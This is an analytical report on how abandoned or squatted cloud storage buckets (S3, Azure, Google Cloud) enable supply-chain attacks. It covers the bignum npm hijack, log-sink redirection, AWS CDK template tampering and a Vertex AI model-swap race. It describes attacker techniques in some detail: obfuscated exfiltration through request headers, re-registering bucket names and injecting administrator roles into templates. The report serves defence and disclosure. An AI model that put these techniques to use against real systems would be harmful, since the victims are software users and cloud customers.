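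Digests can change even when the software hasn't. In January 2023 GitHub changed how it compresses the source code archives it generates automatically. GitHub's *Git archive checksums may change* (2023) explains that this gave the archives different digests even though their contents were identical. GitHub reversed the change, but it promises stable digests only for archives that developers upload themselves.

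Homebrew has since written instructions for maintainers on handling a mismatch. If the digest changes but the version number doesn't, Homebrew treats it as a possible attack, and maintainers normally wait for the vendor to confirm the change. If both change in the usual format, they merge the update. According to the guide, an attacker who controls the download address could therefore pass off a malicious file as a new version. A fixed digest protects users between releases, but at each release someone has to decide whether the new file is genuine. GitUp's 2018 recipe checked GitHub for new releases, so a stranger who controlled only the bucket couldn't easily have announced a false one.

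When a user asked Homebrew about abandoned buckets, its security manager answered in *Potential Mitigation for Abandoned S3 Buckets in Casks* that the problem was outside the project's threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. Removing every recipe without a versioned address would upset many users, and the manager saw no better option than changing nothing. Homebrew still permits `no_check`, but it now deprecates and eventually removes applications that fail Gatekeeper's checks.

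In *Feature Request*, kinueng (2024) asked GitUp's developers to publish a digest with every release. The digest would help anyone who checked their download against it, provided the developers published it outside the bucket.

### Build files, scripts and web pages

POM files, the component lists that Java build servers requested, had much weaker protection. Many of the requests went to the bucket `fabric-artifacts-private`, which had apparently once distributed Fabric, a crash-reporting tool that many mobile apps included. Fabric's owners replaced it with another product, and at some point the bucket was deleted.

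An attacker could alter a POM file to add a component of their choosing, and the build server would fetch it and include it in the finished product. watchTowr describes this as immediate control of hundreds of servers, but that depends on the component. A plug-in for the build tool runs on the server during the build. An ordinary library usually runs only later, on the computers and phones of the people who install the product, which may be more useful to the attacker.

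Maven repositories, the usual source of these components, conventionally keep a digest beside each file, so whoever re-registered the bucket would have controlled the digest too. Build tools can also check signatures, but watchTowr considered the chance that these servers did so vanishingly small. It cites no survey, though few people who work with Java would disagree. Since 2020, Gradle, the build tool watchTowr had in mind, has let projects keep a list of expected digests and keys with their own source code, but each project has to set this up itself.

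Some of the logged downloads came from curl, a common tool that scripts use to fetch files, and had no visible protection. Curl checks the HTTPS certificate, but any further verification is up to whoever wrote the script. One request was for a Windows program belonging to BOSH, a system for managing large numbers of virtual machines. watchTowr found a public script that downloads this file and packs it into an archive called `agent.zip` without verifying it. As watchTowr understands it, BOSH runs the contents of that archive on every machine it manages, so one bad download could have spread to all of them.

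That is good evidence about one script, but a careful script that downloads a file with curl and then checks its digest would leave the same log entry. The requests from what appeared to be card-processing servers also came from curl and were for another BOSH program. Nobody outside the payment company knows what its scripts did next.

The Anaconda-related installer was itself a script. Its name contained the word "latest", so its contents presumably changed with each release, and a fixed digest would have had the same problem as GitUp's.

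Scripts for web pages run in the visitor's browser. The project echo-chamber-js told site owners to add a line to their pages that loaded its code from a bucket. A stranger who controlled that code could have read what visitors typed on those pages or stolen the cookies that keep them logged in. Browsers can check such a script against a digest in the page, which is sound because the site owner controls the page. But the owner has to include the digest and update it whenever the script changes.

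### Machine images, templates and VPN configurations

A substituted virtual machine image would give the stranger more control than a substituted program, which has to get past the security already on the computer that runs it. The stranger would choose everything on the virtual machine, including its user accounts and remote login service, and could record any password later typed into it. The images in the logs were for a small version of BOSH that developers run on their own machines using the tool Vagrant. Vagrant checks an image against a digest if the project's author supplies one.

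The damage would start inside the virtual machine, which is only partly isolated from the laptop because Vagrant shares the project's folder with the virtual machine by default. It is unclear how many of these images anyone was about to start, since the user agent in the one published request suggests an automated link test.

Whoever substituted an infrastructure template could control what it set up in a customer's AWS account. The companies behind two VPN products had published templates for setting up their appliances this way. One template was part of an automation script in an archived project, and others were behind buttons on GitHub that launched the setup with a few clicks. A manual from one of the companies also directed customers to an archive of templates, and watchTowr notes that the manual gave them no way to check the archive. CloudFormation, the AWS service that carries out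 these templates, accepts a template's address but no digest to check the file against.

According to watchTowr, a stranger could have used a template to create new permission roles, give outside accounts access, read unrelated storage, delete log entries or lock the whole account for ransom. CloudFormation can do only what the person launching the template, or a role they assign, has permission to do, so watchTowr's statement that it would carry out any task the attacker defined is slightly too strong. CloudFormation also requires explicit confirmation before it creates permission roles. But people who set up network appliances tend to have broad permissions, and they would expect a template of this kind to need that confirmation.

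A person has to launch the template, but the VPN appliances that requested `baseconfig` appear to have done so on their own. Such a file contains certificates, keys and routing information, and watchTowr equates control of it with full administrative control of the appliance. Someone who re-registered the bucket could then have connected to the company's internal network as an employee would, or redirected and intercepted traffic passing through the appliance.

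This may be the most serious case in the study, but it is also one of the least certain. Because watchTowr didn't have the code that made the requests, it couldn't tell whether the appliances would have checked a signature or accepted any configuration they were sent.

### From a request to a compromise

A request in the logs could have led to a compromise only if several further things were true:

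| Condition | Evidence from the study |
|---|---|
| A stranger can claim the bucket's name | Demonstrated for about 150 names |
| Something requests a particular file | Logged more than 8 million times, with few counts of machines |
| The client downloads a substitute | Not tested, but it follows from how S3 works |
| The client's checks let the file through | Known for some clients from their design or source code, with no general survey |
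| The client, or its user, runs or loads the file | Not tested |
| The file can then reach something valuable | Inferred from network names and a few AWS identities |

watchTowr measured only the first two conditions, though the third almost certainly held. The fourth rules out much of the traffic. GitUp and Houseparty users are the largest groups of clients with a published count. Most of those clients were requesting Sparkle feeds, and Sparkle would have refused to install a substituted file, so an attacker would have had to deceive each user with false release notes. There are only individual log entries for the unprotected curl downloads.

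The fifth condition excludes web crawlers and link checkers, which fetch files but never run them. It also excludes substituted files that don't work. A program that expects a library and gets something else will usually fail, and somebody may investigate. Schneier writes that a real attacker would have modified the code in the buckets. But the buckets were empty, so the attacker would first have had to find or build a working copy of each file.

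The comparison with SolarWinds, which both he and watchTowr make, fails on the fourth condition. The SolarWinds attackers got into the company's build process and added their code before the update was signed, so customers received malware with a valid signature. Re-registering a bucket's name doesn't give anyone the developer's signing key. The comparison fits the build files, scripts and templates much better, because no signature protected them and one bad file could spread through other people's products.

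Researchers could only measure the fifth condition by giving strangers' machines a file that reports back when it runs. watchTowr declined to do this to the build servers, and took a dig at the security company Snyk over packages that do something similar. Evidence that someone can complete the whole chain therefore has to come from attackers.

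## The bignum package hijack and other evidence of real attacks

In 2023 an attacker took over an abandoned bucket and used it to put malware into bignum, an open-source package for exact arithmetic on very large numbers. Programmers install bignum through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. GitLab's *GMS-2023-1685* (2023) reproduces the project's own advisory, dated 24 May. The security company Checkmarx published an analysis of the malware, *Hijacking S3 Buckets*, on 15 June, according to SC Media's *Attacker seizes abandoned S3 bucket to launch malicious payloads*. Checkmarx called the attack the first of its kind that anyone had observed.

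### Why installing bignum downloaded a binary

Most npm packages contain only JavaScript, which runs unchanged on any computer. According to the security company ReversingLabs, a few, such as bcrypt and sqlite3, also wrap C or C++ code, so installing them means producing machine code for the particular system. bignum is one of these. It does its arithmetic with OpenSSL, a library better known for encryption, according to Proofpoint's *Software Supply Chain & The Cloud*.

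Compiling such code takes time and requires a compiler, which many users don't have. bignum's developers therefore compiled it in advance and put the resulting files, called binaries, in an S3 bucket. During installation, a helper program called node-pre-gyp downloaded one of them. (Checkmarx names the helper as node-gyp, which is the tool for compiling. The advisory is probably right, since downloading finished binaries is what node-pre-gyp is for.)

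The advisory and Checkmarx agree that versions 0.12.2 to 0.13.0 downloaded binaries from the bucket and that 0.13.1 can't download binaries at all. Checkmarx adds that 0.13.1 was already more than three years old when the attack happened. Only people still using an older version were at risk.

Checkmarx puts the bucket's deletion about six months before its post, or around December 2022. The owner had therefore kept the bucket for at least two and a half years after the last version that used it, but that wasn't long enough, because a few people still used the versions that needed it. Neither account identifies who deleted the bucket. The advisory calls it "expired", but S3 buckets have no expiry date.

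Deleting the bucket broke very little, because the download was optional. If it failed, the installer got the binary from the user's own machine, which with node-pre-gyp usually means compiling it there. A user with a compiler might have noticed only a slower installation, so nobody had much reason to deal with the old address. After the attacker re-registered the name and uploaded new binaries, the installer started downloading from it again.

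The attacker re-registered the bucket name within a little over five months of the deletion. Checkmarx writes that the attacker noticed the bucket's sudden abandonment. This suggests the attacker was watching for deletions, but Checkmarx gives no evidence of that. The attacker could just as well have found the bucket by searching old packages for missing ones.

### What the replacement collected

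The replacement binary still did bignum's arithmetic, so programs that used it kept working. The attacker had prepared more than one, and Checkmarx published separate digests for the malicious files belonging to versions 0.12.5 and 0.13.0. An attacker exploiting watchTowr's empty buckets would also have had to prepare replacement files, and bignum's public source code presumably made that work easier.

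The binary also collected information about the computer and its user, which Checkmarx lists as user IDs, passwords, environment variables and the computer's name. The passwords are doubtful, because Checkmarx mentions two functions, `getpwd` and `getuid`, and neither name points to a password. `getuid` returns a user's numeric ID. `getpwd` probably refers to the current folder or to the system's list of accounts, which doesn't contain the passwords themselves on a modern Linux machine. The environment variables may have been more useful to the attacker. These are settings that a system passes to the programs it runs, and on build servers they often include access keys.

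The binary sent the data out by making an ordinary download request to the same bucket, with the stolen information in the user agent line. Checkmarx doesn't explain how the attacker retrieved it, but a bucket's owner can log every request, including its user agent, as watchTowr did. The attacker could have read the stolen data in those logs without running a server. An administrator watching the network would have seen requests to an Amazon address that bignum had used for years.

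The binary was also hard to recognise. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products, didn't flag it. The binary's author had stored the bucket's address in reversed pieces that the program joined only when it ran. Checkmarx's researcher noticed odd text in the file and had to work through the machine code to find the rest.

### Why the package looked unchanged

The bignum package on npm contained JavaScript, C++ source code and the address of the bucket. None of these changed, so a reviewer who compared an affected version with a copy from three years earlier would have found them identical.

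npm's own digests didn't help for the same reason. A project can record the digest of each package it uses, and npm will then refuse an altered one. But the digest covered the file containing the binary's address and not the binary, which arrived later from somewhere else. The developers could have closed this gap by putting the expected digest of each binary inside the package.

Many companies freeze the versions of the packages they use, or install from internal copies, partly to keep out malicious updates. Checkmarx points out that these companies would have kept contacting the hijacked bucket. The old versions of bignum were the dangerous ones. Freezing does help against more familiar npm attacks, in which the attacker publishes a malicious new version. AWS describes how a group linked to North Korea did this to the packages debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios in March 2026, each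 time after deceiving a maintainer. Users who stayed on the old version of axios were safe.

### How many other names are exposed

One case proves that the attack works but not that it is common. The weakest evidence of its frequency is exposure, where a stranger could have claimed a name that software or documents still referred to. Evidence that an attacker actually claimed the name is stronger, and evidence that identifies a victim is stronger still.

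After analysing bignum, Checkmarx searched for other open-source projects with the same weakness and reported that dozens of packages were vulnerable. It describes the method only as a "quick search" and doesn't list the packages, explain how it chose them or give their download numbers. It also doesn't say whether the packages fetched the files automatically or checked them after downloading. The claim is plausible, but nobody could repeat the search from what Checkmarx published.

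Checkmarx claimed all the abandoned buckets it had found and put a notice in each, so at least those names were available to register. These buckets returned a file, unlike the empty ones in watchTowr's study. An installer can't run a notice as a binary, so the installation would probably fail, which is inconvenient but gives the user a reason to investigate.

A better-documented count comes from *It's By Design*, for which Surana and Gamazo Sanchez searched Microsoft's public source code, container images and npm packages between January and April 2024. They found more than 8,000 names of deleted Azure resources that a stranger could have claimed. Only some were storage accounts; others included web applications and public IP addresses. Microsoft took ownership of the names the researchers reported. The number is large for one company, especially one that presumably knows the rules of its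 own cloud better than most customers do.

SentinelOne's *Re-Assessing Risk* (2025) reports that in one year the security company warned its clients of more than 1,250 subdomains at risk of takeover because of deleted cloud resources. It doesn't report how many of these subdomains attackers took over.

### What attackers scan for

Attackers certainly look for buckets, but most of the scanning that researchers have measured has a different purpose. Izhikevich and colleagues began their decoy experiment in February 2022 with 112 S3 buckets. They named 48 of them after companies, universities and government bodies, and others after entries in public name-guessing tools. They gave 40 buckets random names and leaked half of those names on sites such as GitHub and Twitter.

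The first visitor arrived within 40 minutes. The five buckets that attracted the most activity all had "tesla" in their names, and `teslaproduction` alone received 2,538 attempted operations from 467 IP addresses. Each bucket contained the same nine bait files. Visitors downloaded a fake client list more often than any other file, and some uploaded malicious scripts.

These visitors were guessing names to find buckets that somebody had left open, so a "no such bucket" error meant a wrong guess. Someone planning to re-register a name wants that error, but only if software still requests files from that address. Nearly every name a scanner could try is unregistered, and almost none of those names would ever receive a useful request. The attacker therefore has to test names found in code, documents or DNS records.

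Both kinds of traffic appeared in one of Surana and Gamazo Sanchez's logs. They claimed an Azure storage account called `accountname`, a placeholder common in tutorials, and in four weeks received about 54,000 requests from 2,176 IP addresses. Most were attempts to guess container names or find files with login details. But more than 1,000 came from Microsoft's network and were for Word documents whose names were long random identifiers. A scanner would not guess such names, so some program must already have had them. These requests are much better evidence of a real takeover risk than the scanning the researchers cited.

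Newer measurements show that attackers read published software quickly. In a Stony Brook University study, researchers published 300 decoy container images, one of which exposed an AWS key. Somebody abused the key 7.86 seconds after the image went online (Markovic, 2026, *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*). Container images also contain bucket addresses. A bot that searches every new image for keys would need only a small addition to collect addresses too, although the study didn't test whether any bot does.

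AWS's incident response team has seen attackers scanning for DNS aliases that point to missing resources, according to AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight*, written after March 2026. AWS gives no figures.

### Names that attackers have claimed

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues report the largest count of successful hijacks. In January 2020 they began monitoring about 1.5 million web addresses that pointed to cloud services and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular sites. After a few months they noticed that some addresses that had long stopped working were now showing similar "under maintenance" pages. Behind those pages were thousands of others, many advertising gambling.

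They then based a search method on this pattern. Every week they downloaded each site's home page and, if necessary, its sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages. When many unrelated sites changed in the same way at about the same time, they examined the new content by hand. They extracted typical keywords and other features from confirmed cases, tested these against harmless sites, and used them to search for more cases. By 2023 they were monitoring 3.1 million addresses.

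The paper's abstract gives 20,904 hijacks, while the body gives 17,698 distinct domain names. Attackers may have taken some names more than once, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. Its breakdown by service includes these:

| Service | Names monitored | Hijacks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Azure web applications | 690,779 | 8,347 | 1.21% |
| Amazon S3 | 1,137,613 | 5,876 | 0.52% |
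| Azure Traffic Manager | 140,183 | 2,980 | 2.13% |
| Azure blob storage | 20,389 | 0 | 0% |

The paper prints 0.21% for Traffic Manager, which looks like an error. The storage hijacks were all on S3 and make up about 28% of the total. Azure's blob storage had none, though at S3's rate it would have had about 105. Azure's limits on reusing account names may explain this, but the researchers didn't test that. Another table in the paper gives only 2,227 hijacks for S3's website addresses, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

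Even the S3 cases were all subdomain takeovers, which depend on a DNS record at an organisation's own domain. They are good evidence that attackers re-register bucket names in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about software like bignum, whose installer didn't need such a record. The researchers also looked only at web pages, so they would have missed a bucket that contained a malicious binary but no home page.

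The motive doesn't apply well to old software buckets either. About 75% of the abuse was search engine spam, which works because a page on a respected company's domain ranks higher. Gambling sites then paid for the visitors. An old bucket full of installers has no comparable reputation to exploit. Frieß and colleagues retrieved 2,628 program files linked from the hijacked pages and found almost no malware. The files included 181 different Android apps, most of them for gambling.

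Attackers were still taking over abandoned cloud names in 2025. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, describe a group they call Hazy Hawk, which had been claiming such names since at least December 2023. It took over a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, among many others, and used these names to send visitors to scams and malware. In March 2025 it also took an S3 bucket called `oercommons`. The group's links to the bucket used an older address style that puts the bucket name after the first slash, which gets past filters that block a bucket by its hostname. Visitors came through these new scam links, and Portal and Burton don't report old software fetching anything from the bucket.

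In the earlier study, Frieß and colleagues saw no attacker take over a subdomain by obtaining its old IP address. They reasoned that it wasn't worth the effort because cloud providers assign addresses at random. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Researchers Take Over 5 US Treasury Subdomains for About $3 Each* that in November 2026 researchers from the security company Intruder took over five US Treasury subdomains this way for about $3 each. The earlier finding may not last, because the effort no longer seems much of an obstacle at that price.

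### Who the known victims are

Researchers can identify the victims when attackers hijack websites. More than 300 organisations confirmed to Frieß and colleagues that attackers had hijacked their subdomains. There is less evidence of harm to visitors. With help from a threat intelligence organisation, the researchers found 83 stolen login cookies for sale that matched three of the hijacked subdomains in name and date.

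The bignum hijack still appears to be the only well-documented attack on software that fetches files from deleted buckets, and nobody has publicly identified a victim. The advisory states that the binaries sent data from users' computers, and Checkmarx confirmed this by reverse-engineering them. But neither says how many people installed the binaries, names an organisation that lost data or reports any later misuse of stolen keys. The number of installs could be very small, since hardly anyone still needed those versions.

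### Why a hijack could go uncounted

The best record of a hijack is the bucket's log, but the attacker owns the bucket. The original developer can't see who downloads the substitute, and AWS doesn't publish that information. If the attacker later deletes the bucket, the address returns the same "no such bucket" error as before the hijack, so outsiders can't tell that one happened.

Routine checks can also miss a hijack. AWS warns that checking whether a DNS name resolves won't detect an attacker who has already claimed the resource, because the name resolves to the attacker's copy. Antivirus companies are slow to add hijacked names to their blocklists. At least one had flagged only 135 of the domains Frieß and colleagues found.

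A subdomain hijacker often leaves a public trace. To offer HTTPS under a company's domain, the hijacker normally needs a new certificate, and public logs record new certificates. A company that watches those logs may learn of the takeover within hours. A bucket hijack adds no log entry when software contacts the bucket at its Amazon address, because S3's existing wildcard certificate already covers the name.

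The remaining place where someone might notice the attack is the user's computer. If the substituted program works, its user has no reason to complain. Someone who later discovers a stolen access key may blame phishing or a leaked file, and would have to connect the theft with a package installed months earlier. Checkmarx researcher Guy Nachshon, quoted on the malware in The Hacker News' *S3 Buckets* (2023), told SC Media that "no one will know" when an attacker takes over an abandoned address like this.

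All of this makes undetected cases likely, but there may not be many, because attackers may have better options. The group that compromised axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, needed to deceive only one maintainer. The bignum attacker had to build working replacements for an obsolete package and then wait for the few people who still installed it.

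## When software writes to a bucket that has changed hands

Software that uploads to a deleted bucket can leak its data without any malware. If a company's server still sends its nightly backup to a bucket name that a stranger has since registered, the stranger can receive the backup. The bignum attacker, by contrast, needed malware to send stolen data out inside download requests.

The checks that stop a substituted download don't help here. A digest or signature lets the recipient confirm that nobody has altered a file, but the backup is genuine. The sender has to check who owns the bucket. It normally logs in to the storage provider before uploading, but this identifies only the sender, not the bucket's owner. Encrypting the backup first, with a key stored elsewhere, would stop the stranger from reading it, though the company would still have lost its backup.

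A new bucket normally refuses uploads from other customers, so a stranger who re-registers the name must also open the bucket to the sender or to everyone. Software does try to upload to strangers' buckets. Maciej Pocwierz's bucket received 100 million upload requests in a day.

### Unit 42's tests on six services

Companies often set up an automatic data stream and then leave it alone. In Google Cloud Logging, which collects records of activity in a customer's systems, a rule called a sink sends chosen log entries to a destination such as a bucket.

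Unit 42 created a sink, deleted the bucket it wrote to, and created a new bucket with the same name in a separate project that represented an attacker's. (A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources.) New log entries then arrived in the attacker's bucket. The sink's settings still looked valid because the bucket name in them was correct.

The researchers got similar results with five other services:

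| Service | What it sent to the new bucket | Where Unit 42 re-created the name |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Logging | Log entries | Another project |
| Google Pub/Sub | Messages between programs | Another project |
| Google Storage Transfer Service | Scheduled copies of files | Another project |
| S3 replication | A copy of each new object | Another AWS account |
| Amazon Data Firehose | A continuous stream of records | Another AWS account |
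| Azure Monitor | Logs and metrics | Another subscription in the same tenant |

In the S3 replication test, the researchers set up a rule to copy files between two buckets in the same account. After the destination bucket changed hands, the same rule sent the company's files to an outsider. Unit 42 says it re-created the S3 name immediately, so the wait of hours or days that AWS describes evidently doesn't always happen.

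### What an intruder gains by deleting a bucket

The tests represent an attack by someone who has already broken into a company's cloud and can delete its bucket. It isn't obvious what such an intruder would gain from the attack. Unit 42's main example is Google's Storage Admin role, which gives full control over buckets and their contents, so anyone with that role can already read the archived logs.

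But the role doesn't include permission to change where a sink sends its logs. Swapping the bucket redirects the logs without that permission. The logs would also keep arriving after the company discovered the break-in and locked the intruder out, unless somebody checked who owned the bucket.

The intruder has to empty the old bucket before deleting it, so anyone looking for last month's logs would find them missing. Unit 42 argues that companies may not notice this quickly when a bucket holds only backups or long-term records, which people rarely open. A deleted Google bucket name typically becomes available within seconds, and Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot routing and storing logs* explains that Cloud Logging writes to buckets in hourly batches. A quick intruder might therefore finish the swap between two batches without interrupting the stream or causing an error.

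Unit 42 knew of no real attacker using the technique, but it expected such attacks to be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Still, an intruder with this much access can often copy the data instead, which is simpler and doesn't destroy anything.

### When the owner forgets the stream

Unit 42 also describes, but didn't demonstrate, a case in which the owner deletes the bucket and forgets to remove the sink. An outsider could then register the name and receive the logs without breaking into anything. This is closer to what happened to Fernhill, the invented printer software company, except that the dangling reference is in the owner's own account, where the owner can find and delete it.

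When a sink can't find its destination, Google also records an error and sends a daily email to the project's technical contacts, or to its owners if nobody has named a contact. Before Google changed how sinks work, those emails would presumably have stopped as soon as a stranger claimed the name and opened the bucket. Anyone who had been ignoring them could have assumed that a colleague had fixed the problem.

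The outsider would also have to learn the bucket's name. Fernhill's download address was in public guides, but a company has little reason to publish the name of a bucket that only receives its logs. A forgotten log stream is therefore harder to exploit than an abandoned download bucket, unless the bucket's name is easy to guess.

### What Google changed and why Azure was less exposed

Google fixed the sinks in June 2026. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its logging and monitoring products rate the flaw as medium severity and explain that sinks had relied only on the bucket's name. While Cloud Logging is writing to a bucket, it now checks that the bucket still belongs to the project that owned it when the customer created the sink. If the project has changed, the sink stops and reports an error.

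The fix covers both the intruder and the forgotten stream because it works regardless of who deleted the bucket. The bulletin doesn't explain how Google determined the original project for older sinks, which had stored only a name. This matters for any sink that somebody had hijacked before the fix.

Customers have good reasons to reuse their own bucket names, so Google couldn't have blocked every re-created bucket. For example, Google Cloud's *Transfer between Cloud Storage buckets* instructs customers who want to keep a bucket's name during a move to delete the bucket and create a new one. Checking the project allows this if the new bucket is in the same project as the old one. A company that re-creates the bucket in a different project of its own has to set up the sink again.

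It is less clear whether Google also changed Pub/Sub and Storage Transfer Service. Unit 42 says in general terms that Google has adjusted how such streams interact with buckets, but the June bulletin mentions only Cloud Logging. The company-wide Google Cloud *Security Bulletins* from 29 June to 28 October 2026 announce no similar check for the other two services, though Google may have changed them without an announcement. Unit 42 reports no change to S3 replication or Data Firehose, and refers AWS customers to access policies and account-scoped bucket names.

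Azure was less exposed because other tenants have to wait before reusing a deleted account name, so Unit 42 could move the logs only to another subscription in the same organisation. This could still help an intruder or dishonest employee who had few rights in the first subscription and more in the second.

The Azure test is also the clearest example of software not using information it already had. Azure Monitor's settings recorded the storage account's full resource ID, which includes the subscription. But the service delivered the logs using the account's web address, which contains only the name, so they went to a different account from the one in the settings. Microsoft responded by recommending its guidance on dangling DNS records.

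### How CDK wrote a template and read it back

A hijacked log stream leaks data, but the customer's systems otherwise work as before. It is more dangerous when software writes a file to a bucket, then reads it back and acts on it, because whoever holds the bucket can alter the file in between.

*AWS CDK Risk*, by Aqua Security, which sells cloud security software, describes such a loop in the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), an open-source tool that lets developers describe their cloud systems in an ordinary programming language such as Python. CDK turns the description into an infrastructure template and uploads it to a staging bucket, temporary storage from which another service, CloudFormation, then reads it.

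Before using CDK in a region, a customer runs a setup step that creates the staging bucket and several roles, which are sets of permissions. CDK uses one role to upload files to the bucket. CloudFormation uses another to build the system, and by default that role has administrator rights over the whole account.

The bucket's name consists of some fixed words, a nine-character code, the customer's account number and the region. Customers can choose their own code, but Aqua expected most to keep the default, which is the same for everybody. Anyone who knew the account number of a customer using the default could work out the name.

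If a stranger took the name before the customer set up CDK, the setup failed with an error, and the customer could get around it by choosing another code. The serious problem arose when a customer completed the setup and later deleted the bucket. Aqua suggests that some did this to stay under AWS's default limit, then 100 buckets per account. The roles remained, so CDK still treated the setup as complete.

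A stranger could register the name and open the bucket to uploads. The next time the customer deployed something, CDK would upload the template to the stranger's bucket. A small program there could add to the template an administrator role that the stranger could use. CloudFormation would then read the altered template and create that role in the customer's account, along with everything the customer had asked for. Aqua reports that it could take over a target account this way.

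The bignum attacker had to build working replacement files. With CDK, the victim uploads a current, working file, and the attacker only has to add to it. The deployment can still succeed, so the developer has no obvious reason to investigate.

CloudFormation has no way to accept a digest, although one would have been unusually easy to use here. Fernhill's problem was getting the right digest to old copies of its installer, but CDK had just created the template itself and could have sent CloudFormation the template's digest.

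### How many CDK users were exposed

Aqua checked each of 38,560 known AWS account numbers in three popular regions. It looked for one of the roles that CDK's setup creates under the default code, then for the matching staging bucket. If the role existed but the bucket didn't, a stranger could claim the bucket's name. An attacker could run the same checks, since they work from outside the accounts.

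Aqua found CDK in 782 accounts, about 2% of the list. Of these, 81 were missing at least one staging bucket, which is about 10% of the CDK users and 0.2% of all the accounts. Some lacked buckets in several regions, so it counted more than 100 missing buckets.

AWS later told Aqua that about 1% of CDK users were susceptible, a tenth of the rate Aqua found. Aqua doesn't explain the difference, but its list contained publicly known account numbers, which may belong to older or more experimental accounts than average. AWS could see all of its customers, so its figure is probably the better estimate of the overall rate, although Aqua doesn't report how AWS defined a CDK user.

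Neither figure measures how many accounts an attacker could have taken over. Aqua's test would count someone who tried CDK once, deleted the bucket and never used the tool again, but an attacker who claimed that bucket name would never receive anything from them. The test would also have missed customers who used other regions or their own code. Aqua doesn't report any attacks on real customers.

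### Why upgrading CDK was not enough

Aqua reported the flaw on 27 June 2024, and AWS confirmed on 9 August that it had finished the fix. From version 2.149.0, CDK's setup adds a condition that limits the role that uploads files to buckets in the customer's own account. If someone else owns the staging bucket, the upload fails, so CloudFormation never reads an altered template.

However, CDK creates the role during the original setup, and installing a newer version doesn't change it. Customers who had set up CDK with version 2.148.1 or earlier could remain exposed after upgrading until they ran the setup again or added the condition themselves. AWS notified affected customers on 15 October and added a warning to the tool the next day, more than three months after Aqua's report.

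Google's fix for log sinks and AWS's fix for CDK both add a check on who owns the bucket. Both systems had relied on the bucket's name alone. Log sinks now also check the bucket's project, and CDK's upload role now also requires the bucket to be in the right account. Neither company had to change any bucket names, because the names were a problem only when used as proof of ownership.

Aqua Security also recommends that customers treat their account numbers as secrets, but this is a weaker defense. AWS's documentation states that the numbers aren't secret, and *Bucket Monopoly* reports that a GitHub search for strings containing account numbers returned about 157,000 results. Keeping a number private may delay an attacker trying to guess a bucket's name, but an ownership check works even if the attacker guesses correctly.

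### Buckets that AWS services created automatically

The CDK study grew out of Aqua's earlier work on bucket squatting, which Kadkoda and two colleagues presented at Black Hat. In February 2024 they found that a stranger who created a bucket first could mislead six AWS services: CloudFormation, Glue, EMR, SageMaker, Service Catalog and CodeStar.

Most of these services created a bucket automatically when a customer first used a particular feature in a region, often without the customer's knowledge. Some bucket names contained the account number. CloudFormation's contained 12 random characters instead, which gives about 4.7 quintillion possibilities, too many to guess. But the characters were the same in every region, so anyone who found one of a customer's bucket names in published code could work out the names for the other regions.

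An attacker could register the names for regions the customer hadn't used yet and wait. The consequences depended on what each service did with the files. CloudFormation and Service Catalog could deploy altered templates, and Glue, a data processing service, could run altered scripts. In SageMaker, the attacker could read or change the data that customers uploaded to train machine learning models. CodeStar only failed with an error.

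After an attacker altered a Glue script, AWS's web console still displayed a cached copy of the original. A customer who reviewed the script in the console before running it would have seen the original, but Glue would have run the altered version.

EMR, another data processing service, came closest to avoiding the problem. When AWS created the role for an EMR workspace, it included a condition that the bucket belong to the customer, which blocked the attack. But setup then failed, and a customer might respond by choosing an existing role with broader permissions or copying the permissions AWS suggested on screen. The suggested permissions left out the ownership condition, so the attack worked with them.

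AWS fixed five of the services by June 2024, generally by changing them to use a different bucket name, or prompt the customer for one, if the original was already taken. It was already retiring CodeStar and no longer let new customers create projects in it. The same mistake has since appeared in AI products, including a code security tool from AWS (2026) and Google services that Amiad examined in *Kicking the Bucket*.

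## AI tools that used a bucket without checking its owner

In 2026, cloud providers and outside researchers disclosed at least six flaws of this kind in Google and Amazon tools for building or running AI systems. In each case, the tool used a bucket with a predictable name without checking that the customer owned it.

| Product | What passed through the bucket | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
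| Vertex AI, model uploads | Trained models | 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, probably others | 1.144.0 and 1.148.0 |
| Vertex AI Experiments | Saved experiments | 1.21.0 to 1.132.0 | 1.133.0 |
| Gemini Enterprise | Imported company data, error logs | Google runs the service | December 2025 |
| Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit | Files for building an agent (AWS gives no details) | Before 0.1.13 | 0.1.13 |
| AWS Security Agent plugin | Customers' source code | Up to 1.0.0 | 1.1.0 |
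| AWS Security Agent MCP server | Customers' source code | 0.1.0 to 0.1.5 | 0.2.0 |

These are mainly cases of bucket squatting, not re-registration. Most of them could probably also happen after a customer deleted a bucket, although the people who disclosed them don't discuss that.

### A model upload into a stranger's bucket

Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google's platform for training and running machine learning models. Developers often control it through a Python library, the Vertex AI SDK. When a developer uploads a model, the SDK copies the model file to a staging bucket. A Google service account then reads the file from there, and Google loads it onto a server when the developer deploys the model.

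If a developer didn't choose a staging bucket, the SDK built a name from the project ID, some fixed words and the region. For a project called `my-project` in Iowa, the name was `my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1`.

In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) reports Unit 42's finding that the SDK then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. If there was no such bucket, the SDK created one in the customer's project; otherwise, it uploaded the model to the existing bucket. A stranger who knew the project ID, which is often public, could therefore create the bucket in their own project, open it to other Google Cloud users and wait for the upload, without any access to the customer's project.

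The stranger would receive a copy of the model, which could be valuable in itself. They could also replace the model before Google read it. Hadad measured about 2.5 seconds between the upload and Google's read, which is too short for a person to make the swap but long enough for a program that reacts to new files. In the recorded test, the program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model after 1.4 seconds. Google's service account then read the replacement, and changing the file in the bucket after that would have had no effect.

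The model in that test was 601 bytes, and many real models are millions of times larger. Hadad doesn't report how the timing changes with model size. A large model takes longer to upload, but the replacement can still be small, so a larger size may not protect the customer much.

### Why loading a model can run code

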